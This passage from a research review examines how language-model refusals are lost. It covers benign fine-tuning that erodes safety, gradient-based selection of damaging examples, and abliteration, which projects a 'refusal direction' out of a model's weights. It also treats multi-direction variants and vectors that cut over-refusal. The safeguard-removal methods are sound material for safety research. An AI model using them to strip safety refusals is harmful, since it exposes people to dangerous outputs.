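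The other versions fit the same pattern. With cues in a fixed position, initial refusal ranged from 64 to 100 percent, but harmful compliance never exceeded 17 percent. With scattered cues, harmful compliance rose from 11 to 32 to 69 percent as initial refusal rose from 33 to 43 to 91 percent.

Each version was trained only once. In other experiments, repeated runs on identical data have differed by as much as 26 points, so chance could explain the gap between 11 and 32 percent but is unlikely to explain the one between 5 and 69. A more serious problem is that an answer counts as harmful compliance here if it simply contains no stock refusal phrase. In the paper's main experiment, 94 percent of the same model's answers contained no such phrase, yet a language model judge rated its answers only 2.82 on average for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. After training on openly harmful examples,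 the average was 4.64. Many of the answers counted as compliance were evidently of little help to anyone with bad intentions.

That main experiment used 1,000 harmless examples whose wording made refusal more likely. An automatic content filter flagged none of them. The model refused 34.2 percent of the prompts before training and 1.9 percent afterwards. On ordinary instructions that were not in the training data, refusal rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, so the model had not simply collapsed. Average harmfulness also rose on the two other models tested, which had three and four billion parameters.

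In the first of two further experiments, Wang and colleagues took 100 harmless questions, each with a fixed answer, and reworded them into four sets of prompts that the model refused at different rates. When the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the prompts before training, its average harmfulness after training was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. With the original wording, it stayed at 1.00. The answers, number of examples and amount of training were the same throughout, so this is the paper's cleanest evidence that initial refusal matters, although it too rests on one run per set.

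In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on a fixed total of 1,000 examples and varied how many came from the refusal-provoking set, with ordinary Alpaca examples making up the rest.

| Refusal-provoking share of the data | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (no refusal phrase) | 11% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 72% | 94% |
| Average harmfulness (1–5) | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 2.27 | 2.47 |

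When refusal-provoking examples make up no more than about half the data, the effect is small, and most of the increase comes after 70 percent. But the dilution experiment shows that keeping these examples in the minority is not enough to prevent harmful compliance. Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 refusal-provoking examples and added 500 to 2,000 ordinary ones, either dialogue summaries or school mathematics. With 2,000 summaries, the refusal-provoking examples made up only a third of the data, yet harmful compliance was 96 percent. With 2,000 mathematics problems, it was 56 percent. Average harmfulness did fall, to between 1.53 and 2.43.

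So the proportion alone does not determine the outcome. The absolute number of refused prompts may matter, or ordinary data may protect refusal better when they look like the refused prompts, as the Alpaca examples in the table did. Compliance also rose as more summaries were added, which has no obvious explanation and is probably noise between runs.

The paper is less convincing on whether the two kinds of training make the same change inside the model. If the shift from refusing to complying causes the damage, training on the same prompts paired with refusals should cause none. Wang and colleagues tried this, but the resulting models refused 66.5 or 100 percent of ordinary harmless instructions, so their perfect safety scores are not evidence for this explanation, and the researchers call the question unresolved. They also found that, across the full weight matrices they examined, the update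 from the refusal-provoking data had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with one harmful fine-tuning run and 0.30 with another. Training on the same questions in their original wording gave nearly the same values, 0.11 and 0.29. A clearer difference appeared only in the 5 percent of weights where the two harmless updates diverged most. The weight update from the refusal-provoking data is therefore only weakly similar to those from harmful fine-tuning, even though the model's behaviour changes in the same direction.

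### A few conflicting examples

An older explanation of why benign fine-tuning does damage blames particular examples in the data. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless examples whose effect on the weights resembles that of harmful ones. They scored each example z by

s(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

where g(z) is the normalised gradient for that example, g_harm is the average gradient for a few harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. A high score means that training on z makes harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely, at least for one small step.

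Llama 2's harmful compliance rose from 0 to 66.5 percent after training on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, compared with 13 percent after 100 random examples and 3.8 percent after the 100 lowest-scoring ones. Training on examples chosen by similarity of internal states, without using gradients, raised compliance to 71 percent, slightly more than training on 100 openly harmful examples did. The comparison with safe answers was essential, because when He and colleagues ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful data, the lowest-ranked ones did as much damage as the highest. How far an example pushes the model away from refusing seems to matter at least as much as how far it pushes towards harmful answers.

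Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, reached a similar result without comparing examples to harmful data. They selected outliers, which are examples with unusually large gradients. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 outliers from Dolly raised its average harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, while 100 random examples raised it only to 1.21. Their first selection consisted mostly of answers a few tokens long. Training on these damaged refusal, probably because it changed the first words of an answer, where refusal usually begins. It also made the model's replies too short to be useful, a problem they solved by correcting the selection for length.

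If these studies are right, most harmless data are safe for fine-tuning, and a company could remove the examples that weaken refusal. It is less clear which examples those are. He et al. found that the worst were often lists and mathematics problems, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that mathematics data usually leave refusal intact.

### A fragile link in the late layers

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) reject the idea that a few examples are the main cause. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, harmful compliance on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2 to about 75 percent. When they trained on the 100 examples with the least conflict, compliance was 52.7 percent using He's ranking and 66.7 percent using Guan's.

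Guo and colleagues describe the damage from the different subsets as comparable, which slightly overstates their similarity. Under He's ranking, the least conflicting examples did between 9 and 29 points less damage than random ones, depending on how the model had been trained to refuse. Conflict affects how bad the damage is, but examples with almost no conflict still cause it.

This result contrasts sharply with the 3.8 percent that He and colleagues measured, even though both teams used 100 examples and the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. But the models differed, and Llama 2's over-refusal on XSTest suggests that it was unusually inclined to refuse. He and colleagues also used a different set of prompts and counted only answers with the top harmfulness score. Random examples may be enough to undo refusal in a model that refuses less firmly, while a firmer model requires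 selected ones.

Guo and colleagues' own explanation is that safety training leaves the model's recognition of harm largely as it was and adds a link, late in the network, from that recognition to a refusal. Fine-tuning breaks the link. Part of their evidence concerns sensitivity. For a small weight change Δθ, the model's refusals change by roughly

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, built here from the gradients of the log-probability of refusing. If F has one very large eigenvalue, a small step in the matching direction changes refusal a great deal. For refusals, the single most sensitive direction held 49 percent of the sensitivity they measured, against 27 percent for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity of one part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science.

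Some of that rise would occur under any explanation, because the gradient of a log-probability is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. Guo and colleagues ran a test with a similar weakness, in which they copied internal states from the undamaged model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing, but the model computes its first word directly from that state, so a large effect was almost certain. The study of 138 models found the change already visible in the middle layers, which suggests that the damage is not confined to the end of the network.

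Recovery is better evidence that the model still knows what is harmful. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is harmful from scratch, so the knowledge must have survived. Making the answer begin with an apology, without changing the weights, also cut compliance from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. The recovered models kept most of their general ability, but the tests of that ability contain no harmless requests that look harmful. Wang's failed control shows that a model can score perfectly on harmful prompts by refusing nearly everything, and this kind of repair might bring over-refusal back.

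The damage from 100 random examples also depended on how Guo and colleagues trained the model. With low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning, harmful compliance after 100 examples was 2.4 percent, lower than before training. It rose to 44.8 percent only with 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered Llama-3.1's score on a general knowledge test by almost 14 points.

Other work falls between these positions. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights drifted steadily towards those of a harmfully fine-tuned model, and some examples contributed much more than others. Safety declined only slightly during most of the drift, then collapsed. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Even if the first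 updates avoid the weight directions to which safety is most sensitive, the curvature of the training loss can push later updates into them. Under their assumptions, the decline in safety initially grows at least with the fourth power of training time. At the fourth power, doubling the time would multiply the decline about sixteenfold. Scoring examples only by their first training step, as He and colleagues did, would miss this later effect.

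Two papers propose reasons why refusal is so easy to lose. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute this to the uniformity of refusals. Half of Llama-3 8B's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", and models learned a fixed refusal much as they learned an arbitrary fixed sentence. In one comparison, a model trained on a stock refusal gave harmful answers 80 percent of the time after further benign fine-tuning. A model trained to explain what was wrong with each request did better, at 61 percent, but most of its answers were still harmful. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, point to attention heads involved in both refusal and false statements, so training for accuracy can also weaken refusal.

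### What the explanations predict for over-refusal training

Over-refusal training by definition uses prompts that the model refuses, and its examples show the model answering them. It therefore meets Wang and colleagues' first condition from the start. How far the change spreads to harmful requests depends on whether the model can learn a narrow exception.

It probably can't do so easily with realistic data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to cues that models pick up from harmful training examples, including cues that are harmless in themselves. A varied collection of wrongly refused questions would contain many such cues in many places, much like the scattered version in Wang's experiment. A narrow collection, such as questions about stopping computer programs, might not change how the model responds to harmful requests, but it would also do little to help a shopkeeper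 who asks about theft. Broad data helps the change spread to new harmless prompts, as the developer wants, but may also spread it to harmful ones. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model with cues in a fixed position had become more willing to answer other harmless questions, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

If the conflicting-examples explanation is right, over-refusal data are close to the worst case. The prompts resemble harmful ones and the examples answer them, so most would probably score high on He's measure. A company that filtered out the high-scoring examples would then lose most of the data it needs to reduce over-refusal. At best, some wrongly refused prompts would conflict much less than others, and training the model to answer those would be enough to reduce over-refusal.

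The late-layer explanation is more encouraging. If any sufficiently large update can break the link, refused prompts are not especially dangerous, and a developer could limit the damage with small updates and a few added refusals. Wang's experiment with four sets of prompts counts against the claim that refused prompts are not especially dangerous. The model was trained on the same answers for the same amount of time with low-rank adapters, yet average harmfulness was 1.00 with the original wording and 2.03 with the prompts it refused most. Generic drift cannot explain that difference. Guo's account fits it if the link is fragile in general and training on refused prompts weakens it most directly, which seems the most plausible reading of the two papers together.

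Evidence on the remedy is mixed. When Qi and colleagues added up to 1,000 refusals of harmful requests to the Alpaca data, harmful compliance in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 percent to about 20 percent, still well above the original 5.5 percent. Guo's ten examples did far better, but they came after the damaging training, not during it. For over-refusal, *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) trained on harmful prompts together with 100 harmless look-alikes from XSTest, OR-Bench and two other sets. The models then answered more of the look-alikes and reportedly remained safe on a separate set of harmful prompts. Because the method adjusts internal activations directly, this result does not show that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data would work as well.

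## The refusal direction and its removal

Fine-tuning changes refusal by training a model on example answers. Abliteration finds the internal signal that leads to a refusal and deletes it. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this without training it or writing example answers. Abliteration is a method of refusal removal, but the signal it deletes also contributes to over-refusal, so how that signal works matters for both practices.

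### The residual stream and the direction in it

Language models process text in layers. For every token, the model keeps a vector of up to several thousand numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a fixed vector for that token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result:

x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector at the start of layer l. Attn is the contribution of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is the contribution of a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Layers pass information to one another only through these running sums, so if an early layer detects that a request concerns explosives, later layers get that information from the stream.

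To find the refusal direction, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests and average the stream over each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,  r̂ = r / ‖r‖

where r̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For any state x, the inner product r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along the direction. Subtracting that part leaves a state with no component along it:

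x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀx)

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (5,1) and a harmless mean of (1,1). Their difference r is (4,0), so r̂ is (1,0). A state of (4,3) has a component of 4 along r̂, and removing it gives (0,3). The second number, which might represent the topic of the request, is unchanged. Both means become (0,1), so later layers can no longer distinguish the average harmful request from the average harmless one. The projection erases the gap between the means, whereas subtracting the same fixed amount from every state would have kept it. The harmless mean also moves from 1 to 0 along r̂, which is one reason abliteration can affect ordinary answers. Adding r instead turns a harmless state of (1,3) into (5,3), which has the same component along r̂ as the harmful mean.

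The "refusal direction" may not represent refusal itself. It is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Because the model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, this difference could represent harm, danger or the decision to refuse. Testing harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses would help to separate these possibilities, and some researchers find a separate direction for over-refusal.

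### Why the weights can hold the same change

Removing the component while the model runs requires control over the software that runs it. The change can also be permanent, because the stream is a sum and the projection is linear. A layer's contribution is a weight matrix W multiplied by some input a, and

(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)(Wa) = [(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W] a

where I is the identity matrix. Projecting the output is therefore the same as projecting the matrix once and saving the result. If no matrix can write along r̂, no term of the sum has a component along it, and neither does the total. In the two-number example, a layer that used to add (2,3) would now add (0,3). The change to each matrix is the product of just two vectors, which makes it smaller than almost any fine-tuning update.

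The argument fails if the model rescales the coordinates of a layer's output by different amounts before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose the edit removes the direction (1,1), and the edited layer outputs (1,−1), which has no component along that direction. If the model then doubles the first coordinate, it adds (2,−1), which does have one. Several recent models rescale their outputs in this way, so the same edit removes less from them for reasons unrelated to their safety training.

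### Thirteen chat models

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing one direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers in every model family. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. One model, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. The second experiment matters as much as the first because damage to the model could explain a loss of refusals, but would not easily explain fluent refusals of harmless requests.

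Arditi and colleagues also found that a string of text known to bypass refusal in one small model nearly eliminated the direction from the stream, while random strings of the same length did not. This suggests the model uses the direction in normal operation, although the test covered only one model and one string.

Even after the refusal direction was removed, a system prompt could still make some models refuse. On HarmBench, three edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent of harmful requests with their usual system prompt, and with about as many without it. Three edited Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80 percent without their system prompt, but with only 4 to 23 percent with it. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety instructions, though further tests suggested that its wording does not fully explain the difference. The prompt offers little protection for an open-weight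 model because users can leave it out.

Abliteration needs harmful requests but no answers to them, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Over-refusal training uses preference pairs and fine-tuning data, and it also updates the model differently, even where the resulting behaviour is similar.

### One direction or many

Several later papers argue that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They rewarded a candidate if removing it made the model answer harmful requests, if adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and if removing it left harmless answers unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones:

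{ λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero }

The vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another, and every direction in the cone should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

Directions at right angles can still interact. When the researchers removed one of two such directions, the other also weakened in later layers, because the model's layers are not linear. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others in the residual stream, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

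This shows that refusal can be interrupted in several ways, but a single mechanism could still produce it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers in its stream exceeds 4. Whether it refuses depends only on the direction (1,1). For a harmful request with state (3,3), removing (1,0) leaves (0,3), whose sum is 3, so the model answers. Removing (0,1), or any direction between the two, also works. This model has a two-dimensional cone whose edges don't affect each other, even though a single sum determines whether it refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they generated with the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

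Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, stayed closer to the original method. They used a self-organising map, which places a grid of points among the model's states for harmful requests so that each point represents a group of nearby states. Subtracting the mean state for harmless requests from each point gives one direction per group. With only one point, this is the ordinary difference between means. In all eight models tested, removing several of these directions led to more compliance with harmful requests than removing a single direction. Compliance rose from 15 to 88 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 39 to 96 percent in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 81 to 88 percent in an older Qwen model.

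The map accounts for only part of this advantage. Piras and colleagues chose the best combination by scoring up to 512 of them with an automatic judge, so their method had many more chances to find an edit that worked. The directions were also mostly close to one another and to the single direction, which suggests that they reflect one broad structure. In Llama 2 7B, removing seven of them reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless means from 8.82 to 2.18, much as the projection in the two-number example merges the two means.

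*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derives directions from 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular, but adding any of them raised refusal and over-refusal together. Which direction was added mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as a moral judgement or a statement that the model has no body. At the highest strengths the models refused almost everything, so part of the similarity in the directions' effects is a ceiling effect, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

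Across three models and 11 directions, removing the direction for one kind of refusal usually stopped less than a quarter of refusals in a pool of all kinds, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70 to 87 percent. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its kind, with all the parts at right angles to one another, then a cosine of 0.5 between kinds means that the shared and specific parts are equally long. Any one direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part. Averaging 11 directions shrinks the specific parts to about 30 percent of their length, which raises the cosine with the shared part to 0.96. The directions can therefore be distinct and still have a large component in common, and an estimate from too narrow a set of requests may miss much of it.

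The most direct test of how many directions must be removed to suppress refusal is *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), which removed between one and five from two small models. Removing one was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, and removing more added little. Different ways of calculating the direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Young cites similar evidence from Llama 3 8B, in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones, such as one related to role-play, modified it.

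When Wang, Miehling and colleagues instead instructed the models to refuse every request, removing the safety direction barely affected the refusals. Five directions computed specifically for these refusals also failed to stop them, either having little effect or making the answers incoherent. This fits the idea that a model can refuse on instruction through a different mechanism, but it may partly reflect how the researchers found the directions. They compared the model's states after it had already written a refusing or agreeing answer, and the differences at that point may not be what causes a refusal.

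The evidence suggests that refusals of harmful requests share one large component, along with smaller ones that vary by topic and circumstance. Removing one well-estimated direction is often enough to suppress refusal. Removing more can help when the estimate is poor or the smaller components still cause refusals.

### Whether newer models resist

If newer safety training spread refusal across more directions, abliteration should have become harder. The developer of an alternative method says it has, and calls direction-based removal "woefully inadequate" on the latest models. His method adjusts each weight matrix until its outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction.

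Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models, giving every edit the same search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the first word of harmless answers. The WildGuard classifier judged the answers to 972 harmful prompts. The table shows each change as the newer model's remaining refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based figures are averages of three or four methods.

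| Older → newer model | Refusal before editing | Change, direction-based | Change, alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 |

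After direction-based removal, newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. Some of the increases had little to do with resistance to removal. The newer Qwen models refused more than the older ones by about the same margin before and after removal. The Gemma increase came entirely from Young's set of 200 requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model refused less than the older one after removal.

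The results also depend heavily on chance. When Young repeated the search for the two smallest models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Young ran each method only once on the larger models. Allowing for this variation, only the OLMo increase from direction-based removal held up under both statistical models that Young tried.

Even the OLMo result is hard to interpret, because both OLMo models rescale their layers' outputs. When Young corrected one of the methods for this, the correction removed more refusal from the newer model than from the older one, but a gap of 57 points remained for that method. Something other than rescaling therefore makes Olmo 3.1 harder to edit by direction. Its refusals may begin in more varied ways, since such variety made single-direction removal less effective in a much smaller OLMo model.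 Training designed to resist abliteration is another possible cause, but Young did not test whether it explains any of these differences.

A determined person could still remove nearly all of Olmo 3.1's refusals. The alternative method left it refusing 10.8 percent of harmful prompts, and an altered version that was already public refused only 0.7 percent. A public altered version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent, compared with 14 percent for Young's best edit. Young's figures come from a limited search, so they overstate how much refusal would survive a better one.

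The edits also significantly reduced over-refusal in 41 of Young's 42 edited models. In the other model, the edit had failed to remove refusal at all. A test using only harmless prompts would therefore not distinguish abliteration from over-refusal reduction.

### What removal costs

Abliteration usually has little effect on general knowledge and reasoning. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a similar result for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. After the edit, five of them improved slightly or lost at most 0.2 points on a general knowledge test, and the largest model lost 2.1 points. Removing a random direction as a control changed the scores by no more than 0.6 points.

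Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, fall more consistently, by between 1 and 3.5 points in the largest models Arditi and colleagues tested. The test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, so answering it well may depend on some of the same caution that produces refusals. The size of the drop also depends on which direction is removed. For Gemma 2 9B, Wollschläger and colleagues measured a fall from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference between means, but only to 56.7 with a direction trained to leave harmless answers unchanged. Part of the loss therefore comes from an imprecise edit, not from the absence of refusal.

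Performance can fall further when removal is stronger or the task is specialised. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edit that reduced refusals to 49 percent and left the score on one military test almost unchanged, but lowered another by 16.2 percent. At the strongest settings, TruthfulQA scores fell by as much as 21.8 percent, while school mathematics showed no significant loss. An organisation with a legitimate reason to remove refusals would have to test the model on the tasks it cares about, because general scores would not reveal such a loss.

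The average scores of Young's 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Limiting how much the edit changed the first word of harmless answers did not prevent the larger losses. Correcting for rescaled outputs caused much larger losses in some models, including an average of 21.4 points in Gemma 4. More complete removal of refusal can therefore damage a model, although the public versions of Qwen3.8 and Olmo 3.1 refused very rarely and their capability scores changed by less than a point.

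### What counts as successful removal

These refusal rates depend heavily on how the answers are judged. In Young's tests, a search for stock refusal phrases agreed fairly well with WildGuard before editing, with a kappa of 0.73, but kappa fell to 0.39 after editing. Edited models often answer a harmful request and add a warning at the end, which the keyword search counts as a refusal and WildGuard does not. In the public versions that Young tested, the keyword search found refusals in 22.9 percent of full answers and WildGuard in 6.4 percent. The 7-point average difference mentioned earlier comes from searching only the first 100 tokens of answers from Young's own edits.

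This affects the edits as well as their evaluation, because the tool Young used chooses among candidate edits by counting refusal phrases. It can select a model that has only stopped using those phrases. WildGuard's figures aren't fully reliable either, because nobody has checked its judgments of edited models against those of human readers, although a second language-model judge mostly agreed with it.

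A model that no longer refuses may still give useless answers. A separate classifier rated only about 75 percent of the non-refusing answers from Young's larger edited models as harmful. Young also cites a study in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but barely improved its performance on a security task, where its score rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same test. Arditi and colleagues list 7 percent harmful compliance on HarmBench for an unedited Qwen 7B chat model, while Piras and colleagues measured 43 percent for the same model. For Llama 2 7B with one direction removed, Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6 percent, but Piras and colleagues could not reproduce that figure and found no harmful compliance. These gaps are about as large as many of the differences that researchers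 attribute to better methods or more resistant models.

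## Whether mistaken and justified refusals are separate inside the model

Abliteration usually removes mistaken refusals along with justified ones, as it did in Young's edited models. If the two kinds depended on different directions in the model's activations, a developer could delete the direction that causes mistaken refusals and keep the other. Reducing over-refusal and removing refusal would then be the same operation applied to different directions.

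### A vector for false refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried exactly this. They computed the usual refusal direction v̂ from harmful requests, and a second vector w from harmless look-alikes that the model was inclined to refuse:

w = μ_look-alike − μ_harmless

The look-alikes were 128 prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench. When Wang and colleagues removed w from Llama 2 7B, the model answered every OR-Bench look-alike in the test, but its harmful compliance also rose from 2.3 to 46.1 percent. The two vectors overlapped, so removing one weakened the other. They therefore subtracted the overlap first:

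w′ = w − λ v̂ (v̂ᵀw)

With λ at 1, w′ is at right angles to v̂. They then removed w′ from the model with the projection that abliteration uses.

Suppose again that a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers in its internal state exceeds 4. Ordinary requests average (0,0), harmful ones (5,0) and look-alikes (2,3), so the model refuses both harmful requests and look-alikes. Here v̂ is (1,0) and w is (2,3). Projecting w out of the harmful state turns (5,0) into about (3.5,−2.3). The sum falls to 1.2, so the model answers the harmful request. Subtracting w's overlap with v̂ first gives w′ = (0,3). Projecting out w′ instead turns the look-alike state from (2,3) into (2,0), so the model answers the look-alike. The harmful state stays at (5,0), so the model still refuses the harmful request.

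The correction worked in much the same way in five real models. The table gives percentages before and after the edit. The XSTest column covers 66 harmless prompts that Llama 2 7B was especially inclined to refuse. The first set of harmful prompts comes from the same sources as the prompts used to find v̂, and the second, JailbreakBench, is a separate test set.

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful compliance, same sources | Harmful compliance, JailbreakBench |
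|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 39.1 → 25.8 | 43.9 → 42.4 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 5 → 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 52.4 | 13.6 → 6.1 | 3.1 → 6.1 | 4 → 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.2 → 34.4 | 86.4 → 57.6 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 3 → 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.5 → 73.3 | 75.7 → 65.2 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3 → 69.5 | 59.1 → 48.5 | 2.3 → 0.8 | 5 → 5 |

Over-refusal fell in every model, though usually by less on XSTest than on the data set used to derive the vector. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning changed by about a point at most. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because the two harmful sets have only 128 and 100 prompts. In Llama 2 7B, compliance with harmful prompts rose from 1.6 to 5.4 percent, or from two prompts to seven, which could be noise or a real tripling. The best evidence that mistaken and justified refusals are separate comes from human readers, who found that the edited Llama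 2 7B complied with none of XSTest's closely matched harmful prompts and refused 14.8 percent of the harmless ones.

Lowering λ leaves some of the overlap in w′, so the edit removes more refusal. With λ at 1, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8 it answered with a warning that this could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it explained without the warning. But at 0.6 it also agreed to help build a browser extension that would set a shop's prices by customers' gender, income and ethnicity, which it had declined to do at 0.8. None of the λ values that Wang and colleagues printed gave both a plain answer to the first request and a refusal of the second.

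The models also differed in how well their two kinds of refusal could be separated. As λ fell, Llama 2 13B answered many more look-alikes while its harmful compliance stayed low. In the other three models tested this way, harmful compliance rose faster. Some of the separation may also be due to depth in the network. After the subtraction, Wang and colleagues chose the most effective vector from any layer. In Llama 3 8B, the best candidates for justified refusals were around layer 13, while those for false refusals moved to around layer 24 as λ rose to 0.6.

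### Over-refusals that differ by task

A single vector for false refusals can only work well if those refusals have something in common. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that they share little. They gave Llama-3.1 8B harmless tasks, such as translating a text or judging its sentiment, where the text itself was sensitive or harmful. They count a refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas as over-refusal, which not everyone would accept.

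They computed a direction for justified refusals and one for over-refusals in each task. A single direction could capture 79.7 percent of the set for justified refusals, but only 46.9 percent of the set for over-refusals. The model's states in the middle layers grouped mainly by task. On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation was as high as 0.45 between tasks, but at most 0.17 between refused and answered requests within a task. The model's state for a wrongly refused translation was therefore much closer to its state for an answered translation than for a refused request for help with a crime. The rate of wrong refusals also depended strongly on the task. In a larger set of prompts, the model wrongly refused 36.7 percent of translations but only 1.6 percent of requests to label parts of speech.

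The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for justified refusals. When Maskey and colleagues removed the justified-refusal direction, justified refusals fell from 65 to 20 percent and over-refusals fell from 55 to 25 percent. The edit therefore reduced justified refusals, which a developer wants to keep, by 45 points and over-refusals by only 30. The relative reductions were closer, at 69 and 55 percent, and the exact size of the difference is uncertain because the original data contained only 48 over-refusals.

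Steering each task separately worked better. It eliminated over-refusal, but justified refusals still fell from 65 to 30 percent. Maskey and colleagues present this as evidence that interventions should depend on the task. It is also evidence that the two kinds of refusal are hard to separate, since a method designed to preserve justified refusals still removed more than half of them.

The contrast is also weaker in other models. With twelve tasks instead of five, the cosine between the two directions was 0.67 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. In Qwen2.5 7B, a single direction captured 74.6 percent of the over-refusal set, almost as much as the 78.9 percent for justified refusals. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown over-refusal to be task-dependent only in Llama.

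These cosines also indicate how much of the over-refusal vector would remain after Wang's subtraction. Removing the overlap leaves 91 percent of the vector's original length at a cosine of 0.41, 74 percent at 0.67, and only 44 percent at 0.90. The more the directions overlap, the less of the over-refusal signal a developer can remove without affecting justified refusals.

### Different directions with the same effect

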